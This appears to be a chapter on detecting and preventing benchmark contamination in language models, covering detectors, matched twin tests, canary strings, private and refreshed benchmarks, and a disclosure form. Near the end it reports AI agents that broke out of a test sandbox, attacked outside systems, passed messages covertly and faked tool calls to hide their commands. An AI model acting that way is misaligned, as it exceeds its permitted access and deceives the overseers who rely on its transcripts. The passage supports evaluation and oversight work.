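Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen text from the training data as more suspicious than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on models with known training data, scoring whole datasets instead of single texts. The AUC was 76% for the simple average, 79% for Min-K% and 90% for the zlib ratio.

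Figures like these can overstate how well a detector works. If the seen texts are old news stories and the unseen ones are new, a detector can separate them by topic without measuring memorisation. To check for this, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, 2026) trained a classifier on the texts alone, without access to the language model. In their first six settings, which drew seen and unseen texts from different sources, the classifier separated them with an AUC of 95%, so they built further settings by splitting a single collection at random.

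LLM Dataset Inference combines weak signals from many items. It calculates several statistics that indicate whether an item was in the training data, then tests whether they give stronger evidence of this for the suspect items than for unseen items of the same kind. The usual threshold is a p-value of 0.1, so even when the method works correctly, it wrongly flags about one clean benchmark in ten.

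The method depends on the two groups being alike. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried it on three sizes of OLMo 2, a model trained on the practice questions of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or of DROP, a reading test. They used each benchmark's test questions as the fresh items. At every model size, the method flagged the practice questions of all three benchmarks as training data, which was correct only for GSM8K. The false results probably arose because practice and test questions differ in difficulty or style.

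### The order of the items

Many benchmark files list their items in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should assign that order no higher a probability than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses this to test for contamination. The tester joins the items in their published order, calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole text, and repeats this for many random orders. If the published order is more probable than each of 999 random orders, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

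For a clean model, every rank is equally likely. A tester who flags models only at p-values of 1% or less will therefore wrongly flag at most one clean model in a hundred, a guarantee that few other detectors offer. However, the test detects only models trained on the items in their published order, so it misses a model trained on items scattered over many web pages or shuffled by its developer.

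The guarantee also fails if the published order is not arbitrary. Reading tests often list all the questions about one passage together, and any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a random one. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to models with 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all of them except the base version of Gemma. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions per passage, so an effect of the grouping would have to be ruled out before trusting that result.

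### Do added examples help or hurt?

Zawalski and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed a different statistic, CoDeC. The tester measures the average log-probability of an item on its own, then measures it again with another item from the same benchmark placed in front. For an unfamiliar benchmark, the added example usually helps because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. For a memorised benchmark, the example adds nothing new and can disrupt recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items whose log-probability falls.

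In the comparison described above, CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9%. One added example was enough, and 100 items gave a stable score. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, partly because their items were so varied that an added example only introduced noise. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark.

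CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of test item, so a high score does not show that the items themselves leaked. Training a model on some MMLU questions also raised its CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not seen. The familiarity could instead come from the official practice questions or from imitations of the test items.

Zarzecki and colleagues found the same limitation in older models with known training data. CoDeC flagged every text collection the models had trained on, but it also flagged every held-out part of those collections, so exactly half its results were correct. On GSM8K, it missed the practice questions for two of the three sizes of OLMo 2. It also flagged the test questions for two sizes, although the developers had kept those questions out of training.

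A reference model makes the scores easier to interpret. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B had seen its test problems before. Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K, both well under the red flag. But Pythia-1.4B, whose training data predate both benchmarks, scored only 14.9% and 1.3%, while Falcon3-3B scored 70.8% and 78.1%. These gaps suggest that the newer models were trained on similar problems. They don't show how much of the difference comes from exposure, because Pythia is also much weaker and may gain more from an added example.

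The full study by Zarzecki and colleagues covered 25 models and included a third method. Of its 335 verdicts, 201 were correct. The third method generates its own comparison texts, so it needs no fresh items, but a benchmark is too small to train a good text generator. With about 2,000 documents per collection, the generated texts were easy to recognise and 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. With nearly the full collections, 23 of 32 were correct.

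### Working from answers alone

If a tester sees only a model's answers, the most convincing evidence of memorisation is recitation. The tester gives the model the beginning of an item and compares the continuation with the original. A long exact match hardly ever happens by chance, so ERNIE's reproduction of HumanEval and the fixes that models recited in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified are strong evidence. Formulaic texts, such as the standard notices at the top of program files, are exceptions because a model can complete them without having seen that particular file.

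However, testing whether models can recite a text misses much of what they were trained on. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) gave older open models the first 50 tokens of a text and measured how closely their next 50 matched the original. This separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of only 73%, because models seldom recite text that appeared just once in their training data.

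Another approach is to hide part of an item and ask the model to supply it. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each of their 513 MMLU questions, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the hidden one. In a separate test, they blanked out the longest word of the question. They flagged a question if the model recovered at least half the words of the option or the exact missing word. This flagged an average of 72.5% of the questions across six models, compared with 13.8% for the web search.

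They conclude that the models have memorised most of these questions, but the figure probably includes many good guesses. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, a sensible guess for the hidden one is 30, and a missing word is often easy to guess from the rest of the sentence. Their baselines of 5% or less assume random guessing. A fairer baseline would be the success rate on newly written questions of the same kind.

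The result for DeepSeek-R1 seems to come from a fault in the procedure. The model recovered no hidden text exactly, yet partly matched 76.6% of the hidden options. In the same study it answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The software may have been reading the model's long reasoning instead of its answer.

Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC to models that don't reveal probabilities. They give the model the start of a text and ask for the next token, once with other texts from the same dataset in front and once without. Then they count how often the added texts turn a wrong guess into a right one, or the reverse. In one example from the training data, the added texts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, so 85% of the changes were for the worse. In a similar unseen text, they helped at 10 and hurt at 1, so only 9% of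 the changes were for the worse.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so the method picks 16 promising ones per text, where the word also occurs in the added texts. For 100 texts, this takes at most 3,200 calls to the model. On 11 open models, the method reached an AUC of 95.2%, close to CoDeC's 96.1% in the same comparison.

The audit did not work on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and the right token appeared at about 1% of positions. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that they had very probably seen scored about the same as datasets from 2026. One reason is that a strong model already predicts most tokens of ordinary prose correctly, so the added texts have little effect on its predictions. The audit also requires an interface that lets the tester begin the model's reply, which some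 providers have withdrawn.

### Comparing a test with a newly written twin

These methods all look for signs of exposure, but Singh argues that interpreting a score requires an estimate of how much exposure has inflated it. A twin test estimates this more directly by comparing a model's scores on the old items and on new ones that match them in style and difficulty. If the model does worse on the new items, the difference is a sign of inflation.

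*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known twin benchmark, GSM1k, which was written to match GSM8K. Writers working without language models wrote 2,108 problems, each requiring a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers disagreed. After a further review, the team chose 1,205 problems whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models find big numbers harder.

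The team then checked whether the new problems were comparable to the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were no harder for them. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets, but this check is limited because both models were weak.

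Some models scored as much as 8% lower on the twin than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the twin at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems in each set and scores near 80%, the standard error of a gap is 1.6 points, so a small gap for a single model could easily be due to chance, but a consistent gap across a family is unlikely to be. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which supports memorisation as part of the explanation.

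Even the models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved over half the new problems. The leading models had no gap, but they may still have seen GSM8K and been able to solve its problems without relying on memory. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap. It seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data.

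#### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark and its twin have 1,000 items each. A model scores 90% on the benchmark and 82% on the twin, a drop of 8 points. Part of the drop may be because the twin is harder. A reference model that has seen neither set drops from 75% to 72%, so we subtract those 3 points from the 8, leaving 5.

Each of the four scores has its own sampling error, and the variances add up:

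SE = √((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.28)/1000) ≈ 0.025

The estimate is 5 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 10. This is some evidence of inflation, but the leak might have added almost nothing. If the two models tend to fail on the same items, an item-by-item calculation gives a smaller standard error, for example 2.1 points if the correlation between their results is 0.3.

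Subtracting the 3 points also assumes that a harder test lowers both models' scores equally. Under item response theory, extra difficulty that lowers one model's score from 75% to 72% lowers another's from 90% to only 88.5%. The unexplained drop would then be 6.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the same scores would be much stronger evidence of memorisation. If the reference model had also seen the benchmark, part of its drop would come from an inflated original score, and subtracting all 3 points would remove too much.

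Comparing a model's scores on a benchmark and on a new set of closely matched questions can't detect gains that carry over to the new set. GSM1k resembles GSM8K so closely that practice on thousands of similar problems would raise scores on both, and the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues found would leave no gap between the two scores.

#### Newer comparisons

Rewording a benchmark takes less work than writing a new one. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and found that six models scored 5 points lower on average. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B lost over 13 points each, while GPT-4o, which had done the rewriting, gained 9. If we treat the two versions as separate sets, each model's change has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. The largest drops are therefore suggestive at most, and the rewriting may have made some questions harder or spoiled them.

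### Before and after the training cutoff

If questions are dated, evaluators can look for memorisation without a second, matched test. They can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. If the model does better on the earlier questions, it may have seen them in training, or the later questions may be harder or concern newer subjects.

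In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from the 26 months to June 2025. They used a language model to turn theorems from some of these papers into 1,643 questions, each requiring several steps of reasoning, and tested eight models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Scores were on average 2.2 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 3.8) on questions from papers published after the models' training cutoffs than on questions from earlier papers.

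Then they blanked out words in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in. This time, three models from 2024 scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on papers published after their cutoffs. For three newer models the drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points, which could be chance, since these questions came from just 400 papers. A drop that earlier studies had found on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, also disappeared when a model rewrote the problems.

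The same papers can produce a drop in score or no drop, depending on how someone turns them into questions. A model may remember the wording of an abstract and gain nothing from it when it has to reason about the theorem. The lack of a drop suggests that memorisation didn't inflate the score on the rewritten questions, but it doesn't show that the source material was absent from the training data.

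### How contamination escapes detection

Later training can hide the fact that a model has trained on benchmark items. Many recent models go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors on models that had first trained on benchmark items with worked solutions. Several detectors could distinguish those items from others. After a short period of reinforcement learning, all ten did worse, although the models' benchmark scores remained inflated. The detectors rely on a difference between the probabilities a model assigns to seen and unseen items, and reinforcement learning had shrunk that difference.

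When the leak came at the very end of training, in a model that could already reason well, most detectors were, from the start, no better than guessing. The model had also become more confident about similar questions it had not seen, so its confidence again differed little between leaked and unseen questions.

Not all later training has this effect. Lau and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning and training on human preferences did not remove their signal in most of the open models they checked. However, they were trying to detect whole collections of training text, which are easier to recognise than half the items of one benchmark.

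Researchers have begun to build detectors for contamination that occurs during reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods performed close to guessing on such contamination, and that a new method, Self-Critique, improved the AUC by up to 30%. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) examine the values inside the network instead of its output, measuring among other things how strongly they react to small changes in the input. Their method also beat the older ones, but it requires access to the model's internals.

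Translating leaked test questions can also make the leak harder to detect. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad trained four models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English (*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, 2026). All four improved, and Mistral 7B went from 57.7% to 69.0%. A newer version of Min-K% identified the leaked questions less accurately than guessing would, and a masked-option test gave a clear signal for only one model, Llama.

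Abbas and colleagues propose checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement rose in three of the models, for example from 18% to 53% in Llama, but changed little in Mistral, which had gained the most. The check can also raise false alarms, because a model that simply knows the answer should give it in every language.

### What can a negative result rule out?

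A detector may find nothing because the test is clean or because the detector is too weak. Shihab and colleagues show how to tell these apart when suitable control items are available. Let e be the difference between a detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If a share α of a benchmark's m items leaked, the average score for the whole benchmark shifts by αe standard deviations. The standard error of that average is 1/√m, so the shift amounts to αe√m standard errors. For an 80% chance of detection with 5% false alarms, it has to reach about 2.486. The smallest share that the detector can reliably find is therefore

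α ≈ 2.486/(e√m)

They measured the difference by training a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading questions, in several forms. The table shows the smallest detectable share, calculated from their values, for a benchmark the size of GPQA Diamond and for one with 1,000 items.

| What the model saw | e | Smallest share, 198 items | Smallest share, 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.0 | 18% | 8% |
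| Paraphrases | 0.7 | 25% | 11% |
| Copies with the words shuffled | 0.44 | 40% | 18% |
| Answers only | about 0 | none | none |

These shares are optimistic because the formula assumes that the average for clean items is known exactly and that the scores behave as they would in a large sample. In nine settings where it gave small sample sizes, the real chance of detection was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%. Simulating the whole test in advance gave safer sample sizes.

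A negative result can limit how much memorisation could have inflated a score. Suppose a detector with e = 0.7 finds nothing on 1,000 items. If the training data had contained paraphrases of more than 11% of the items, the detector would probably have detected this. For a model whose true accuracy is 60%, a leak of 11% adds at most 4.4 points, even if the model correctly answers every leaked item it would otherwise have failed. With the same result on 198 items, a leak could add up to 10 points.

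No such limit follows if only the answers leaked, because the detector had nothing to detect. LeakScale showed that such leaks can still raise scores. With a closed model, outsiders usually can't calculate a limit for any kind of leak, because estimating e requires some items known to be in the training data and similar items known not to be.

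## How can a test be protected from memorisation?

Outsiders can rarely rule out that a test has leaked, so benchmark builders try to prevent leaks. No known protection blocks all five routes by which answers reach a model: leaked items, source documents, later events, familiar patterns, and searching during the test.

### Keeping the items secret

Web crawlers cannot collect test items that are never published. Keeping a test set private prevents only this kind of leak, however, and makes the benchmark harder to use. Wei warns of the friction, since a researcher who wants a score has to go through whoever holds the items. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add that private testing limits how often people can test and that its cost puts open-source developers at a disadvantage.

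Running a private test can also leak it. To test a commercial model, the tester normally has to send every question to the provider's computers. The provider then has the questions, though not the answer key, and could pay experts to solve them. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that people testing closed models through web interfaces had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets.

The developer could instead hand over the model. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a system in which either the test's owner hosts the model or the model and test are brought together in a secure computing environment. But companies that keep their models secret are rarely willing to share them.

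Wei passes on a compromise suggested by the computer scientist Chris Manning, which is to publish one set of items, keep another private, and look for models whose scores on the two differ a lot. If the builder splits a single pool of items at random, the two sets match by design, whereas matching GSM1k to GSM8K took hard work.

The private set must be fairly large to be useful. With 1,000 public and 200 private items, and scores near 80%, the gap between the two scores has a standard error of 3.1 points, so a leak that adds less than about 6 points could easily go unnoticed. Like other twin tests, the comparison also doesn't detect gains from practising the benchmark's patterns.

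### FrontierMath and OpenAI

A private test can lead to a dispute over who has seen it, as happened with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but under their contract Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to say so, which it got only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch AI would use them.

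According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. In a reply quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

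None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise, but a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by collecting similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model does best. The held-out set is only a rough check. If a model scores about 25%, the gap between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and on the other 250 has a standard error of 6.7 points, so an advantage of less than about 13 points on the 250 could be due to chance.

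Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The public questions of Humanity's Last Exam also had many errors, so publishing questions doesn't prevent errors, but it let FutureHouse and the team at Alibaba look for them without asking permission. FrontierMath now has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest.

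### Marked and encrypted files

A public benchmark can include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers filter any document containing it out of their training data. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, put one in its files in 2022. Many later benchmarks included the same string in their own markers so that existing filters would catch them too. Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they work only if developers filter for them and people who copy the test items also copy the string.

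Canary strings have not reliably kept marked documents out of training data. The forum post *reasons to care about canary strings* lists models that have reproduced the BIG-bench string, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model can't guess a long random string, so documents containing it must have been in the training data. But those documents may not have been test files, because blog posts about evaluations also contain the string.

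Google chooses to remove documents that contain the text of benchmark questions rather than filter by the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini defends this as the stronger method because it also catches copies that have lost the string. According to the post's reply, some related material is easy to remove only with the string. Both sides would prefer to use the two filters together, which seems right because each catches documents that the other misses.

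The builder can publish the test as an encrypted file and tell users the password, so that anyone can open it but a crawler collects only unreadable text. This method does not depend on the developer's filters. Angulo and colleagues also recommend a licence that forbids redistributing the items in other forms, and keeping solutions out of the question file. Encryption stops protecting the test as soon as somebody posts the decrypted items.

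Encryption can also protect answers until a set date. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems, and kept the solutions encrypted while participants spent a week working on the problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI judged at least six of its models' proofs likely to be correct, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of those. Such a test can be used only once, and experts have to grade the answers.

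### Contamination-resistant datasets

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish questions in a form that a model can answer but cannot learn from. Let D be the original dataset, φ a transformation of it, and M a model with parameters θ. They call φ(D) contamination-resistant if it meets two conditions:

- **Inference utility:** M(φ(D)) gives valid performance on the task.
- **Unlearnability:** for a loss L, the measure of error that training reduces, training steps ∇θ L(Mθ, φ(D)) fail to improve the model's generalised performance.

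Read literally, the unlearnability condition is too weak. It allows memorisation, which raises the score on D without improving a model's general performance. The condition should also require that training on φ(D) does not raise the score on D.

They add three practical requirements. Recovering the original text from φ(D) should be infeasible or require too many resources, the model should respond to φ(D) much as it does to the original text, and testers should be able to convert φ(D) for use with other models.

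The construction relies on the fact that a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can answer a question using only numbers calculated from its tokens. As the model processes the question, each of its L layers calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key K and a value V, which are used in processing later tokens. Software usually stores these to avoid recalculating them. To begin answering a question of t tokens, the model needs only the stored keys and values and the internal state h of the last token, taken from the second-to-last layer. Ordinary training needs the tokens themselves, because it teaches the model to predict each one from those before it.

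The builder therefore runs each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publishes

({K₁…ₜ⁽ˡ⁾, V₁…ₜ⁽ˡ⁾} for l = 1, …, L; hₜ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾; Y)

where Y is the correct answer in plain text. Other models represent text with different numbers, so testers would have to translate the stored values, for instance with a linear map calculated from the weights of the two models. The files are also large. For Llama 2 7B, 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, though Al-Lawati and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to about 350 megabytes.

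This is still a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from other groups' work on related problems. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have recovered text from stored keys and values, although such attacks work much less well on the newer designs that many current models use.

Simpler attacks also seem possible. Anyone who can run a model from the stored values can ask it to repeat the question. A developer could even train on the answers without seeing the questions, since the stored values and Y are enough to calculate the model's error on each answer. The format would stop accidental collection but probably not deliberate cheating. An encrypted file with a public password offers about the same protection, is far smaller and works with any model.

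Outsiders could not read the questions in this format either, so they would have to trust the builder's judgment that the questions are sound. Tests in which a model holds a conversation or acts in an environment fit the format badly, because what the model reads later depends on what it did earlier.

### Writing new items

An item written after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training data, even if the item is public. If the answer was also unknown at the cutoff, the training data can't have contained the answer either.

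This only works if testers know the cutoff, and developers' statements about it are not always reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) questioned models about dated events and found that their actual cutoffs could differ from the declared ones by months or years. A single model can have several partial cutoffs, because developers add knowledge at different stages of training. New items also offer no protection against an agent that can search the web. Angulo and colleagues point out that such an agent may be able to find a benchmark online the same day it is generated.

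New questions are often based on old documents, which a model may have memorised in training. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend questions whose answers no single source states, so that the model has to combine several. Rewriting the material may also help. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. When fill-in-the-blank questions were copied from a paper, that paper was among the most influential documents, but the source was much harder to identify when a language model had written questions from the same papers.

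#### Refreshed benchmarks

Newly published items soon enter the training data of the next models, so a benchmark that relies on new items needs a steady supply. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) built *LiveBench*, a benchmark of this kind with 18 tasks in areas such as mathematics, programming and data analysis. In some, a model must correct typing errors inserted into recent scientific abstracts, or put the shuffled plot of a recent film back in order. The researchers plan to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest, and to keep the new ones private for a month.

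Scores from different months are hard to compare because the questions differ. White and colleagues report that the ranking of the models hardly changed over the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997. But the first update only added 90 questions, for a total of 1,000, and the second replaced 132. At least 778 of the original 910 questions remained, so the ranking was very unlikely to change much.

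Average scores for the same models fell by about 1.2 points. If all questions counted equally, the models must have scored roughly 5 points lower on the new questions. At that pace, a year of monthly updates would lower a model's score by about 7 points, so a new model that matched last year's best score would be better than the model that set it. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*, each release has a fixed set of tasks, so comparisons within a release are fair. To compare models across releases, testers must rerun the older models, and LiveBench keeps 40 to 50 models on its leaderboard for this purpose.

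A test that relies on new problems has to be updated continually, and some projects fall behind. In July 2026, the latest release of LiveCodeBench, the set of dated programming problems, still only included problems up to April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. A model with a later training cutoff could have seen all of them, as with any ordinary public benchmark.

#### Generated items

A program can generate new items with little effort, and LiveBench uses this method for its logic puzzles and some of its mathematics questions. But new items can follow a familiar template. A program that puts three numbers from 1 to 100 into the same word problem can produce a million items, and one formula solves them all. White and colleagues criticise a version of the MATH benchmark with changed numbers because its problems, though new, still closely resemble those in the training data.

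Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the generator so that anyone can produce a fresh test. They count this as protection against familiar patterns as well as leaked items, but the claim about patterns is doubtful. Fresh puzzles will expose a model that has memorised particular names and numbers, but a developer can use the same generator to make unlimited practice material. A high score might then show only that the model has mastered this kind of puzzle. They also suggest including wrong options that can be told apart from the right one only by reasoning about the evidence, which makes it harder to succeed by following a template.

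#### Unsolved problems

Using unsolved problems protects a test from memorisation because there are no known answers to leak. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 of the open conjectures collected from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models have to prove or disprove them in Lean, a program that checks proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

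Adamczewski and Bloom accept that even this does not remove contamination entirely, because much of a solution may already be in the literature and it can be hard to judge how much the model added. The scores are also so low that the test hardly distinguishes between the models.

Epoch AI's related benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, consists of unsolved problems, so each one that a model solves leaves the benchmark with one fewer. Epoch AI sells access to the checking programs and promises uniform terms with no exclusive access, which avoids the main complaint about its arrangement with OpenAI.

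### Controlling the run

However well a builder protects the test items, an agent may still find answers while it works, whether in the test environment, on the web, or behind a barrier that it breaks through.

The test environment may contain answers by accident. A programming task can come with the project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. Testers have to remove that change, along with solutions in configuration files and anything left over from earlier runs. METR advises restricting which files the agent can open and grading its work on data it can't reach.

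Cutting off the internet stops the agent from searching for answers, but makes the test less realistic, since an agent in real use would be able to go online. METR wants tasks without artificial restrictions, so it compromises by giving the agent local copies of the documentation it needs, or of websites as they stood on a particular date.

Reviewers can read the agent's transcripts for searches, opened pages and reasoning that shows it found an answer instead of working it out. Angulo and colleagues do not count an instruction to avoid looking for answers as a control, because the test would then depend on whether the agent obeys.

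Transcripts are not always reliable either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, who draw on the companies' accounts and an independent investigation, the agents had used a shared store of software packages to exchange messages and had worked out how the benchmark generates its answers. This is possible from the benchmark's published code, so they didn't have to break out to get the answers. The investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, which hid the commands the agents really ran.

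Testers therefore need evidence from outside the environment. They can monitor network traffic, plant marker strings in the answer key so that they can detect any theft later, and check after the run that the barrier held. OpenAI had relaxed its safety settings for this test, and a single incident isn't enough to estimate how often such incidents happen.

### A disclosure form

Angulo and colleagues have designed a form for recording such controls alongside each published score. Its four fields cover the results for different groups of items (strata), the effort put into getting the model's best performance (the elicitation budget), the controls on each of the five routes, and whether others can generate a new version of the test.

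For each route, the tester enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Without "unknown" as an option, honest testers of closed models would be at a disadvantage. The table shortens their example, a test in which an agent has to link diseases to genes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Strata | Four groups of cases, each with its size and interval |
| Elicitation budget | Fixed version of the harness, one attempt, temperature 0, no retrieval |
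| Controls: leaked items | Controlled: scored items not published with answers, marker string included |
| Controls: source documents | Not controlled: items come from published case reports |
| Controls: later events | Unknown: nobody can verify the models' stated cutoffs |
| Controls: familiar patterns | Not controlled: the test measures the difference from a harder variant |
| Controls: answers found during the test | Controlled: network off, transcripts reviewed, no monitoring of the barrier |
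| Regeneration | Items only, no generator published |

The entry for answers found during the test breaks the form's rules. Testers may write "controlled" only if they monitored the barrier, because nothing can fully prevent a breakout. The correct entry is "unknown", and the software that comes with the form flags the mistake.

#### The audit

To see how much of this people already disclose, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents. The 38 that remained after exclusions were 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document and marked every part of the form as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. The kappa values measure how much the coders agreed beyond chance on the 29 documents they had not used for practice.

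| Part of the form | Fully reported | Reported at least partly | Coders gave the same mark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 48% | 0.10 |
| Leaked items | 5% | 21% | 69% | 0.33 |
| Source documents | 0% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Later events | 8% | 16% | 83% | 0.31 |
| Familiar patterns | 8% | 11% | 79% | 0.00 |
| Answers found during the test | 5% | 38% | 55% | 0.24 |
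| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 59% | 0.35 |

No document covered all five routes, and no system card fully reported any part of the form. A system card may cover dozens of evaluations, so some cards may have documented a later evaluation better.

The low kappas have two causes. For source documents, the coders gave the same mark 79% of the time, but nearly every mark was "absent", so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. For strata and answers found during the test, agreement was poor even on a measure that allows for this. Of the 18 remaining disagreements about answers found during the test, 10 were over whether the question applied, and a clarification sent to both coders didn't settle them. When one coder marked some documents a second time, the two sets of marks agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.84. This suggests the instructions were unclear, although two coders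 may also read documents differently.

One of the researchers, who knew what the team had predicted, settled the disputed marks. Depending on those decisions, the share of documents that fully reported strata could have been from 14% to 51%. Angulo and colleagues have since rewritten the unclear rules, but have not yet tested whether people apply the new ones more consistently. Even if they do, the form contains only what testers report about their own work, which outsiders usually can't verify.

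## Does the score hold when the questions or the conditions change?

Even if a model has never seen a test, its score can hold only for those questions, asked once and in one particular way. If a model solves 80 of 100 word problems, a tester can check how far that result extends by writing new problems of the same kind, altering the existing ones, asking them again, or changing the prompt or the harness. A model can do well under one of these changes and badly under another.

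A model's score will change on new problems of the same kind even if no problems have leaked into its training data, because each set is only a sample. If the model's true accuracy is 80%, the difference between its scores on two sets of 100 problems has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a score of 80% on the first set and 72% on the second would be unremarkable. Researchers can use matched tests such as GSM1k, which was written to resemble GSM8K, to check for drops too large to be explained by chance, but this comparison won't detect a model that has learned only shallow patterns common to both sets.

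### Altering the questions

An altered question requires the same reasoning as the original but changes details that should not matter. For example, the original might be "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells half of them. How many rolls are left?" A tester can replace the baker, the 4 and the 12 with blanks and write the solution as a rule that multiplies the two numbers and halves the result. The numbers also need a constraint that their product is even, since an odd product would leave half a roll. A program can then fill in the blanks and calculate each new answer. *LPDS* (2026) describes the templates of GSM-Symbolic, the best-known test of this kind, as having the same parts: variables, constraints and a step-by-step solution.

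The tester can also add an irrelevant detail, such as "Three of the trays are blue." The correct answer stays the same, and a model that uses the 3 in its calculation has probably learned to use every number in the text.

Some testers rewrite the story but keep the answer fixed, as *GSM-SEM* (2026) does. They don't have to recalculate the answer key, and they can generate fresh variants for every run. But this method protects less against memorisation, because a leaked short answer can still help a model after the question is reworded, as it did in LeakScale.

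#### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K problems and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested scored consistently lower on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

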